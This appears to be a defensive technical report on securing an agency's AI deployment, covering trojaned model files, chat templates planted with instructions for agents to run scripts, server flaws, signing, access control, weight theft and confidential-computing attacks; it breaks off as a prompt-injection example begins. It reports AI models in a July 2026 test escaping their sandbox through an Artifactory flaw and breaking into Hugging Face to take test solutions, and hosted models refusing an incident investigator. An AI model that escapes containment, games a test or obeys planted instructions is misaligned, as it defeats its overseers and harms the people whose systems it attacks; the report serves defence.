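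The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign at the end of November 2026 that used Hugging Face pages to lure people looking for game cheats. The attackers' accounts gave each other some 340,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

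Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last tensor. Their publisher uploaded them with the program dormant and later changed the chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which extracted and started the hidden program. In the other three, a trigger phrase activated an instruction in the template for any agent that could run commands, telling it to download and run a script.

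The rate of five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, includes only what the scan could recognise. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) checked the records of Ollama, another service that distributes models, and found that a file with the same hash as a file from one of them was still available there that day. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the agency needs to be able to search its own machines for a file by its hash.

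File scanners have missed attacks like these. The publisher of the two trojan files put half a megabyte of filler after one program, which defeated scanners that read only the last few kilobytes, and compressed the other to remove any recognisable signature. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported earlier models that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. According to the blog Hive Security, attackers have also packed pickle files in 7z archives instead of ZIP to get past the scanner picklescan. Pillar Security showed that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one, so inspecting the page is no substitute for checking the file.

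### Flaws in the servers that run models

An inference server can run an attacker's code even if the model file is clean. Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, found that several inference servers accepted messages over a network connection without checking who had sent them, and used pickle to unpack the contents. Anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server, and from there try to steal prompts, customer data or the model.

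The flaw had spread because developers copied code from each other. Oligo first reported it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found it in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other servers, including SGLang. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had not been fixed. Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type exposed to the public internet, some clearly belonging to servers in live use.

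In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that another serious flaw in SGLang could let a malicious GGUF model file run any Python code on the server through its chat template. Chat templates normally run in a restricted environment, but one SGLang function left out the restrictions. The code would run when a request reached the function that ranks documents by relevance, which a retrieval system like the agency's might well use. CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

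The Hacker News (2026) reports that developers had already fixed the same kind of flaw in vLLM and in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. A page about GGUF templates by JFrog, a software supply-chain company, still described the llama-cpp-python case as the only publicly known one, but the SGLang warning has made that out of date. An agency that relied on the page would have checked llama-cpp-python and missed SGLang.

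Optional components and gateways add further risk. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a flaw in the llama.cpp component that spreads a model across several machines. The fix came out on 24 November 2026, two days before the public warning, so an agency that updates once a month could have run software with a publicly known flaw for weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* covers vulnerabilities in LiteLLM, which passes requests from an organisation's applications to outside AI providers and stores the access keys for all those providers.

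| Software | Date | What an attacker could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | May 2025 | Run code by sending a pickled message | Switch to a newer engine, now the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Run code by sending a pickled message | Authentication of messages |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Run code by sending a pickled message | A safer message format |
| SGLang | April 2026 | Run code through a model's chat template | Version 0.5.11 or later |
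| LiteLLM | October 2026 | Take over the gateway from an ordinary user account | Version 1.83.9 or later |
| llama.cpp, multi-machine component | November 2026 | Crash the server or run code without logging in | Build b12658 or later |

Patching fixes only reported flaws, so the agency should also switch off components it does not use and keep the server's internal connections off any network that other machines can reach.

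### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, the attackers were AI models. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It had also confined the models to an isolated environment, where they could install software only through Artifactory, a program that stores approved packages and passes them on. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks.

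The agents broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines that processed datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took test solutions from the production database. OpenAI described this as an unintended result of the models' efforts to solve the test.

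Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine through a loading script and a template in the dataset's configuration. Model files have similar weaknesses because their scripts and templates can also run code. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

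Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its own software packages were clean. But the incident shows that a capable attacker can get deep inside a major hub. Someone with enough access could replace both a weights file and the hash published beside it, and a customer who compared them would find a match. The agency needs evidence from outside the hub to detect that substitution.

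### How model signing works

A developer's digital signature can provide that evidence. It relies on a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, while anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to create one. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the chat template and the configuration.
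2. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with the private key and publishes the signature with the model.
4. The agency obtains the public key by another route, such as the developer's own website or a certificate from an authority it trusts.
5. The agency uses that key to check the signature on the manifest. If anyone has changed even one hash in the list, the check fails.
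6. The agency calculates the hashes of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest. It rejects the release if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

An intruder at the hub could replace the weights and the manifest but could not sign the new manifest without the developer's private key. This protection fails if the agency gets the public key from the same hub, because the intruder could replace the key too.

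A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored weights. A criminal can also create a key pair and sign malware with it, so the agency has to decide in advance whose signatures it will accept. An old release with known faults also keeps a valid signature unless the developer withdraws it.

Volunteers often convert a well-known model to GGUF or compress it to fit a smaller machine. This changes the files, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. The agency should download the original release, verify it, do any conversion itself, and sign the result with its own key. It should sign the model again after fine-tuning.

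### Admitting a model, step by step

The most direct official advice on these checks is the supply-chain guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and leaves each organisation to set priorities according to its own risks. A March 2026 revision added a model registry and a requirement to keep a bill of materials for AI, and replaced the doubtful 25% figure for data poisoning with "several organisations".

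The guidance lists measures but does not set an order for them. The benefits agency could sensibly start with checks that do not load the model, then run those that do.

1. **Quarantined download.** An engineer follows the link from the developer's own site, to avoid imitations, and downloads one exact version to an isolated machine that holds no case files or passwords. Fixing the version matters because a publisher can arm a harmless-looking template later. Quarantine limits the damage a bad file can do, but a dormant file may do nothing there.

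2. **Format check.** The agency accepts weights only as safetensors and rejects pickle files. Someone reads the chat template and any scripts as carefully as other program code, and removes scripts the server does not need. If only a GGUF file is available, a tool must confirm that nothing follows the last tensor. These checks cannot show what the weights will make the model do.

3. **Scan.** Ordinary antivirus software and a scanner made for model files examine the whole folder, including the contents of archives. A file that a scanner cannot open should fail. A clean scan shows only that the tools recognised nothing. The original guidance said that scanners for malware hidden in models had proven effective against some methods. The revision dropped that statement and tells organisations to assess such tools themselves before relying on them.

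4. **Signature check.** The agency verifies the manifest and the files. If the developer does not sign its releases, the agency can compare hashes with those on the developer's own site, which is weaker because an intruder there could change both. Neither check shows that the developer's training data were clean.

5. **Bill of materials.** An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what went into a model, such as its base model, the sources of its training data and its known limitations. A software bill of materials does the same for the programs around it. When CERT/CC announced the SGLang flaw, an agency with good lists could have found every affected server in minutes. The lists are the supplier's own account, however, and may be wrong or incomplete. They may also miss copied code, since a server that contains a file adapted from vLLM does not necessarily list vLLM as a component.

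6. **Behavioural tests.** The model runs in a sealed environment with invented claimants and no internet access. Staff compare its answers with known outcomes and watch for attempts to reach outside addresses. They should use the same chat template and server version as the live system, because the attack may be in the template. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference answers. Passing these tests does not rule out a backdoor.

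7. **Registry entry.** A second person approves the model, and the agency stores the files in an internal registry with their hashes, bills of materials and test results. Live servers may load models from nowhere else. The registry then becomes a target itself. Artifactory is a product of this kind, and Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for one update after the July intrusion listed eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

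8. **Hash check at every load.** Each time a server starts, it recalculates the hashes and stops if any differ from the approved ones. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, so a machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second needs about 16 seconds. The check detects a file that someone has swapped since approval. It cannot detect changes made in the server's memory afterwards, and an attacker who controls the server can simply disable it.

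A new version of the model, template or server should go through the relevant steps again. Urgent security patches to the server need a shorter process, such as a one-day test on a few machines, so that the server doesn't keep running with known flaws while a patch waits for approval.

### What the evidence shows about finding backdoors

Testers who do not know the trigger have little chance of guessing it. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

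100,000³ = 10¹⁵

possible phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. An attacker may also choose an ordinary phrase or a company's name, which testers would see nothing odd about. Search methods do not have to try every phrase, but they need some clue in the model's weights or answers to guide them.

Waiting for the behaviour to appear by accident is not much better. At the rate of 0.06% or less that Hu and colleagues measured without a trigger, the agency could expect at most three malicious commands in 5,000 ordinary test tasks and might see none. One would justify rejecting the model if the test environment records every command, which is a good reason to log actions as well as score answers.

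Auditors sometimes find hidden behaviour, as Draganov and colleagues did, but their result concerns particular attacks on particular models, so it does not give the agency a detection rate for an unknown model from the internet.

The agency could also try to damage a possible backdoor without finding it. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests pruning (removing some of the weights), compression and further fine-tuning, which it says can reduce some poisoning and malware attacks but often make the model perform worse. These methods seem more likely to work against malware stored in the weights, which usually has to stay intact to run. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training on clean data, so fine-tuning on past benefits cases may not remove a backdoor.

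The directorate also suggests comparing models from different developers. If two models process the same claim and only one recommends a large payment, a caseworker can look at the file. This helps when the models do not share poisoned data or a base model. The agency has to run both, so the comparison makes more sense for payments and changes to bank details than for all 100,000 daily requests.

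None of these methods can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. The agency should assume that any model it admits may still have one, and restrict what the assistant can do accordingly.

### Hosting an open-weight model or using a vendor's

The benefits agency could send each request to a model on a vendor's servers instead of running an open-weight model itself. This would change what the agency can check.

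| What the agency wants to know | Open-weight model on its own servers | Vendor's hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights are running | It can check their hashes at every load | It relies on the vendor, or on attestation (signed evidence of what is running) if the vendor offers it |
| Whether the model has changed since testing | It controls every change | Repeated tests may reveal a change but cannot exclude one |
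| Whether there is a backdoor | It can test answers and inspect weights, without certainty | It can usually test only the answers |
| Whether the server has known flaws | It can check the version, and must install the patches | It relies on the vendor's reports |
| What happens to case files | It can inspect its own machines and connections | It cannot observe the vendor's copies directly |
| What data trained the model | It knows what the developer discloses | It knows what the vendor discloses |

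Hosting the model gives the agency more evidence on most of these points, but not on the training data. The agency could not reproduce open weights without that data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. The directorate recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the components and instructions so that others can rebuild the model and compare the result. Publishing only the weights does not make this possible.

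The extra control from self-hosting is useful only if the agency has the staff to use it. An agency that leaves an old version of SGLang running for six months may be less safe than one that uses a competent vendor. With a vendor-hosted model, the agency still has to secure its own application and any gateway such as LiteLLM. For records on 2 million people, the agency should host the model itself if it can patch its servers within days and keep following the admission procedure. Otherwise it should use a vendor and accept that it will have to rely on the vendor's assurances for several of the checks.

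An agency that prefers a vendor's model still has reason to keep an approved open-weight model available. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first sent the attackers' commands to commercial hosted models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending the stolen credentials mentioned in those records outside its systems.

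## Controlling access to the systems that run the model

The checks on model files end when a server loads an approved model. An attacker who later gets into that server, or into the machines that train the next version, can copy the weights, replace them or read the case files that pass through. The benefits agency therefore has to control which people and programs can connect to each machine, and what they can do there.

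### How a program proves its identity

A program can't log in with a password and a security key as a caseworker can, so developers have often put a password or access key in its configuration file. Such a secret may stay valid for years and usually works from any machine. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (Agarwal and Ranjan, 2026) cites a January 2023 break-in at CircleCI, a service that builds and releases software for other organisations. The break-in exposed secrets belonging to many of those organisations.

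A workload identity removes the need for a stored password. Systems that follow SPIFFE, an open standard for these identities, typically issue one in four steps:

1. The machine proves which machine it is, using a key in its hardware or a signed statement from the cloud platform.
2. A small trusted program on the machine inspects the newly started software and records details such as its hash and the account it runs under.
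3. An identity service compares these details with a list of registered programs. If they match, it issues a certificate that names the program and expires after, say, an hour.
4. The program requests a new certificate before the old one expires.

When two of the agency's programs connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is called mutual authentication. On an ordinary website, only the server has to prove its identity. With mutual authentication, the assistant sends case files only to the genuine model server, and the model server refuses requests from any program other than the assistant.

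A thief who copies a one-hour certificate and its key can use them for an hour at most, while a stolen key that the agency replaces once a year would work for another six months on average. Short lifetimes do little against an intruder who stays on the machine, because the program they hijacked can keep renewing its certificate.

### Segments for training, registry, serving and data

The agency can divide its systems into four network segments and block every connection between them that it has not specifically allowed.

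| Segment | What it holds | Connections it needs | What an intruder there should still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Approved past cases and unfinished models | Reads fixed datasets and writes new models to a holding area | Approve a model or read live records |
| Registry | Approved models, hashes and signatures | Takes models from the holding area after two people approve them | Read case files or sign an altered model |
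| Serving | The assistant and the running model | Reads the registry and sends requests to the data segment | Change stored models or training data |
| Data | Claimants' records, case files and policy documents | Answers requests that pass the policy check | Copy the weights |

Model servers need to read from the registry but never to write to it. Denying them write access prevents an attacker who takes over the assistant from replacing the model that other servers will load. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* recommends signing models with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the key. The module should sit outside the registry. An intruder in the registry could then damage a model file, but could not make the altered version pass its signature check.

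The agency cannot check every message inside a training cluster, because the processors exchange intermediate results many times a second and a policy check of a few milliseconds on each exchange would slow training badly. Training software usually sends these results without encryption or authentication to save time. The agency should treat the cluster as one zone of implicit trust, run one job in it at a time, and put the checks where data enters and models leave. Each job's credentials should expire when the job ends.

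### Five checks on one request

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a claim and draft a letter. The request passes through five checks:

1. **From the laptop to the assistant.** The gateway checks the caseworker's login, second factor and laptop. It then issues a signed token, valid for ten minutes, that names the caseworker and the claim.
2. **From the assistant to the claims database.** The assistant presents its own certificate and the caseworker's token. The policy engine allows it to read this one record.
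3. **From the assistant to the document store.** The assistant presents the same two credentials, and the search covers only this claimant's file and the policy library.
4. **From the assistant to the model server.** Each proves its identity to the other. The policy engine also confirms that the server is running the approved version of the model.
5. **From the assistant to the letter tool.** The policy lets the assistant save a draft but not send it.

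Without the token, the database could identify only the assistant. The assistant works for all 5,000 caseworkers, so it would need permission to read all 2 million records. With the token, a thief who takes over one caseworker's session can reach only that caseworker's cases, about 400 on average. An intruder who controls the assistant is more dangerous, because they could collect tokens as they arrive and read every claim that caseworkers open while the intruder has control.

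The rule for the second check might read:

> Allow the assistant to read a claimant's record if the assistant has a current certificate for the live service and its token shows that the responsible caseworker opened the claim in the last ten minutes. Forbid access if the record is restricted or the laptop failed its latest check. Refuse everything else.

This follows the logic of Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that its engine refuses a request unless at least one permitting rule applies and no forbidding rule does. But the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. If someone misspells the name of the restriction field in the forbidding rule, the engine can allow a request that the rule was meant to block. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes, so the agency should run it before every change. Another tool can prove that a rewritten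 set of rules makes the same decisions as the old one.

These checks add little delay. *ARACDE* (2026), a system that connects existing databases to Cedar, added 5 to 7 milliseconds per query, so five checks would take about 35 milliseconds at most. The engine's decision time barely changed between 10 rules and 10,000. The agency's 100,000 daily requests would produce 500,000 checks, or about 17 a second over an eight-hour day, while the engine in the test handled 1,000 a second. Above 1,400 a second, it ran out of connections and about a tenth of requests failed. The agency would need a spare engine mainly in case the first one breaks down, because a gateway that cannot get a decision should refuse the request.

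The staff time required is less certain. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* describes a zero-trust workshop that covers 700 security controls, including those for AI. If one person spent two hours reviewing each control, reviewing them all once would take 1,400 hours, or most of a working year.

### The control plane

All these checks depend on settings that administrators can change through the control plane, the layer from which they configure the cloud platform. There they can create machines, register programs, edit policy rules, copy disks and turn off logs. An intruder with the same powers can get through the check on the claims database by writing a rule that lets them in, or by registering their own program under the assistant's name.

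The agency should give this layer stricter protection than anything it controls:

- Administrators use separate accounts and dedicated laptops, without email or web browsing.
- Nobody has permanent administrator rights. A colleague approves them for one task, and they expire within an hour or so.
- A second person approves every change to the policy rules, and the policy engine accepts only rules signed with a key held outside the platform.
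- Another team controls the encryption keys for the weights and records.
- The platform sends its logs to a separate system where its own administrators cannot alter them.
- The assistant and the model servers have no network route to the control plane.

Most of these measures target stolen logins and corrupt insiders, but a flaw in the control plane's software may let an attacker skip both the login and the approval. Fast patching helps, but Agarwal and Ranjan report that attackers took only about five days on average to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021. Keeping the signing key, the encryption keys and the logs outside the platform limits what an intruder can do before the patch arrives.

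### The reported breach of Cloud One

The US Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 to run its applications, including systems for pay, logistics and tracking munitions, on commercial clouds. Air Force Materiel Command said in September 2024 that the platform met zero-trust requirements. On 27 November 2026, Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* reported a break-in, citing five anonymous sources. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) followed with an account from one anonymous source.

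The Air Force has not confirmed or denied the breach, according to CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*. Ryan McArthur, of the Pentagon's chief information office, came closest to an official acknowledgement. He declined to comment on the breach, but Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, quotes him as saying that officials were "actively working through their issues" and that the reporting relied on leaked information. Everything known about the intrusion itself comes from anonymous sources.

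| Question | What anonymous sources say |
|---|---|
| Did hackers get in? | Yes, according to three of Reuters' sources and the Associated Press's source |
| How? | Through a software flaw that led to the control plane, according to one of Reuters' sources |
| When? | In early 2026, according to the Associated Press's source |
| When did staff find out? | Within about a month of the report, during an upgrade, according to two of Reuters' sources |
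| How serious was it? | "A big deal", according to one of Reuters' sources; a minor nuisance that did not affect classified or mission-critical systems, according to the Associated Press's source |
| Who did it, and did they take data? | Reuters could not establish either |

If both dates are right, the intrusion went unnoticed for more than half a year. The claim about the control plane comes from one person, and Reuters could not identify the flaw, so the case is weak evidence about how attackers reach this layer.

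Reuters' sources also said that after the discovery, the Air Force paused moving more applications to Cloud One and some users lost their administrator rights. They said staff could not update applications already on the platform, just as a new batch of serious software flaws became public. The benefits agency should expect the same problem, and it needs a tested way to patch its model servers while investigators have frozen the control plane.

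### Could any breach count against zero trust?

John Kindervag, who coined the term zero trust and now works for the security company Illumio, told Bernstein's publication that if a zero-trust system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He spoke after the Cloud One reports but did not refer to that breach.

Kindervag has a point. Loose rules do cause breaches, and a break-in alone does not refute zero trust, which assumes that attackers will sometimes get in. But he could blame the policy for any breach, so his reply can't help an agency decide whether the design is worth its cost. He could say that the policy should have kept strangers away from the software when an attacker reaches the control plane through a flaw in it, or that the policy gave the assistant too much freedom when a claimant's letter misleads it.

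To test the claim, the agency can first write down what the design should prevent. For example, a thief with one caseworker's login and laptop should be able to open only that caseworker's cases, and an intruder on a model server should be unable to change the registry. The agency can then pay testers to try to get past these limits. If they succeed because someone wrote a rule incorrectly, Kindervag is right about that failure. If they succeed while the correct rules are in force, the fault lies in the design or the software that implements it.

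By this standard, some breaches would count against zero trust as organisations usually build it. The standard architecture puts the power to change every rule in one place. Rose and colleagues recognised this danger in 2020. An attacker who gains that power through a software flaw has exploited its concentration, even if every rule was sensible. It is unclear whether the Cloud One breach was such a case, because nobody has published the rules in force or how far the intruders got.

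The platform's earlier history shows why the tests matter more than the label. CNET's *How the Air Force relied on hackers to secure its move* reports that Cloud One passed a standard security checklist, but invited hackers then found 46 flaws in about three months in 2019. The government paid them more than $130,000, or roughly $2,800 per flaw. In 2023, the platform's leaders wrote in FedScoop's *Cloud One* that they had a "100% success rate" against 10 million attempted attacks a year, though they could count only the attacks they had noticed.

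### Stealing weights by copying or imitation

A thief who copies the agency's fine-tuned weights can probe the model for weaknesses in private, and may recover fragments of the cases it was trained on. Network segmentation and short-lived credentials make the weight files harder to reach. Encrypting the files protects them if a disk is copied, unless the thief also gets the key.

The agency can also limit how fast data leaves the serving segment. If answers average 2 kilobytes, 100,000 answers a day come to 200 megabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, as much data as 80 days of answers. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in about two minutes. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second, still far above average traffic, would lengthen that to about 44 hours and give staff time to notice.

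This defence is weaker if the agency has fine-tuned the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged base model. The thief would need to steal only the adapter, because the open base model can be downloaded from the internet. An adapter may be only 100 megabytes, which would pass through the same cap in 17 minutes.

An attacker can imitate a model without access to its files by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model on them. This is called model extraction or distillation. The new model behaves like the original on similar questions but has different weights. In some cases, an attacker can also recover some of the actual weights by querying the model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using the detailed probabilities that the service returned with its text.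 The agency's assistant should therefore return only text, without these probabilities.

Limiting each account's daily requests slows anyone trying to imitate the model by collecting its answers. Caseworkers send about 20 requests a day, so a daily limit of 200 would rarely affect them, but a thief with one account would need 500 days to collect 100,000 answers. With 50 stolen accounts, it would take ten days. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the agency also has to look for similar questions spread across many accounts. The agency's service is easier to defend than a public one because strangers cannot open accounts.

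### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption normally protects files on disk and data moving across a network. But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, which exposes the weights in the server's memory to anyone who controls the machine. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts this area with a key that never leaves the chip, so the cloud company's administrators and the machine's system software cannot read it. The graphics processors that do most of a model's calculations need a similar protected mode.

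The agency also has to know that the protected area is real and contains the right software. Hardware attestation provides the evidence:

1. The agency's key service sends the server a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The processor measures the software it has loaded by calculating hashes.
3. It signs those hashes and the random number with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
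4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights over an encrypted channel that only the protected area can read.

This is one of the few defences that can still work against someone who has taken over a control plane. The intruder could copy the disk or start another server, but would not get the decryption key. The protection fails if the intruder can edit the list of approved hashes, so the agency has to run the key service outside that control plane.

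The protected mode's effect on speed seems acceptable. When Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 graphics processors in 2024, the mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, mainly because moving data to and from the processor took extra work.

Attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. Server software with a known flaw will pass attestation if its hash is on the approved list, and so will a model with a backdoor. Encrypted memory does not stop a model from revealing data in response to misleading text in a letter.

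### Physical attacks since 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let people with physical access to a server defeat these protections cheaply. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory modules and can observe or alter the signals.

The first attack, Battering RAM, came from researchers at KU Leuven and British universities. Their interposer cost about $50 and worked with DDR4 memory, an older type still common in servers. The interposer behaved normally while the machine started and passed its checks, then redirected protected memory addresses to places the attacker controlled. This let the attacker read or replace data that Intel's and AMD's technologies should have protected.

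WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the signals. The processor encrypts memory so that the same data written to the same address always produces the same result, which lets an observer recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. WireTap used this weakness to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations.

In TEE.fail, largely the same team extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that an attacker with such keys could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors and run an AI model without the protection its owner expected.

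Stolen attestation keys are more serious than one exposed server because an attacker can use them to make an unprotected machine look protected. The key service would then send that machine the weights. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

The attacks require physical access to the server, so a data centre technician or someone who intercepts the machine during delivery could carry them out, but a hacker working only over the internet could not. Confidential computing gives the agency good protection against a cloud company's remote administrators and much less against people with access to the building. The agency should accept attestations only from individual processors it has registered, keep those machines in locked and monitored racks, and inspect them after delivery or repair. The physical controls are still necessary because registration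 would not help if an attacker stole a registered processor's key.

### Fixed rules or AI agents as the decision-maker

Several recent papers propose that AI should make the access decisions itself. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built a policy engine from AI agents and tested it in a simulated military network. One agent coordinates the others. Agents for identity, certificates and threats can each refuse a request outright. If none does, further agents look at matters such as the device's condition, and each returns a trust score and its confidence in that score, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into an average weighted by confidence:

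T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here, s is an agent's trust score and c is its confidence. The system allows the request if T reaches a threshold, such as 0.85 for a sensitive zone.

The formula gives little weight to a low-confidence warning. Suppose three agents return a score of 1.0 with a confidence of 0.95, while the agent that reads the activity logs detects something unusual and returns 0.2 with a confidence of 0.4. The weighted average is 0.90, and the system allows the request. Roy and colleagues argue that splitting the work among agents prevents any single compromised agent from granting access. But all their agents run on the same Llama 3.1 model, so text that misleads one may mislead the rest.

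In a test on 160 invented requests, the system wrongly approved 3 of the 80 it should have refused and wrongly refused 5 of the 80 legitimate ones. Ordinary fixed rules based on the same policies made no mistakes. In timed examples, the rules took 0.0007 seconds, while the agents took 46 seconds when only the first group ran and 134 seconds when both groups did.

Roy and colleagues say that agents could adapt faster, explain their decisions and recognise new threats. Their test can't show that agents recognise new threats, because fixed rules handled every request in it correctly. Faster hardware would reduce the delay, although *LLMAC* (2026), another proposal for AI access control, concedes that a language model is always slower than a lightweight rule engine.

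More capable models make fewer mistakes when reviewing access requests. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave AI reviewers 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two rule engines, and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers. A model with 27 billion parameters was right 99.1% of the time. It approved one of the 448 requests it should have refused, and refused ten of the 767 legitimate ones. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family approved 261 of the 448.

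A second AI reviewer, placed after the larger model, eliminated that model's one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. In another test, the smaller model blocked every forbidden action, but mostly because its output was in the wrong format and the system could not read a decision from it. An agency that judges a reviewer by how many requests it blocks could mistake this kind of failure for safe behavior.

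If all 500,000 of the benefits agency's daily checks were legitimate, the 5-in-80 error rate would produce about 31,000 wrong refusals a day. At two minutes each, correcting them would occupy about 130 people full time. The 27-billion-parameter model would still wrongly refuse about 6,500 checks a day, which would take 27 people to correct. At 134 seconds per decision, the system would also have to process more than 2,300 checks at once to keep up.

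AI is more useful for requests that arrive in ordinary language and can wait, such as a researcher's application to use a set of past cases. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on 14 such requests. The model got 10 right on its own and 13 right with fixed rules that automatically refused certain requests. With those rules, it approved none of the requests it should have denied, and a typical decision took less than a minute. Fourteen requests are too few to establish an error rate, so a person should still approve each grant of access.

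The agency should use fixed rules for the five checks on a caseworker's request. AI can help draft those rules and point out suspicious patterns in the logs, but it should not be able to grant access or change a rule without a person's approval.

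## Limiting what hostile inputs can make a model or agent do

Access rules limit which systems the benefits agency's assistant can reach, but people outside the agency write much of what its models read. A dishonest claim can push a fraud detector towards the wrong score, and a hostile letter can lead the assistant to misuse its legitimate access. The agency can help its models resist such inputs through training and filtering, and limit the harm when they don't.

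### Evasion attacks on fraud detectors

Suppose the agency also uses a predictive model that estimates the chance that a claim is fraudulent. In an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to the model's input, chosen to make its answer as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here, x is the original claim, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker chooses the change δ, and ε limits its size. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker adjusts only the input to increase it.

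Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose the model computes a weighted sum of 100 features of a claim, each scaled so that it typically varies by about 1, and the weights average 0.1 in size. Shifting every feature by 0.2 in the attacker's favour lowers the total by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. In a standard logistic model, that cuts the estimated chance of fraud from 80% to 35%. A claimant who can alter only ten of the features this way cuts it to about 77%.

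The agency should therefore base the score mainly on facts that claimants do not supply, such as earnings that employers report to the tax authority. It should also keep the scores secret. Otherwise, a claimant could adjust a claim and resubmit it until the score fell.

Making the model itself robust is harder. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly break published defences against evasion with variants of simple, known attacks. The main exception is adversarial training. Developers search for the worst small changes to the inputs during training and teach the model to answer correctly despite them. This protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best image classifier correctly labelled about 74% of a standard set of small pictures under worst-case changes to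 the pixels, while ordinary classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. These results suggest that even well-studied models remain easy to fool, although the figures do not apply to fraud detectors, whose attackers alter facts rather than pixels.

### From a landlord's letter to an altered record

An evasion attack on the fraud detector produces a wrong score. Prompt injection can produce a wrong action, because the assistant has tools. Suppose a claimant uploads a rent letter from a landlord who has hidden an instruction in it:

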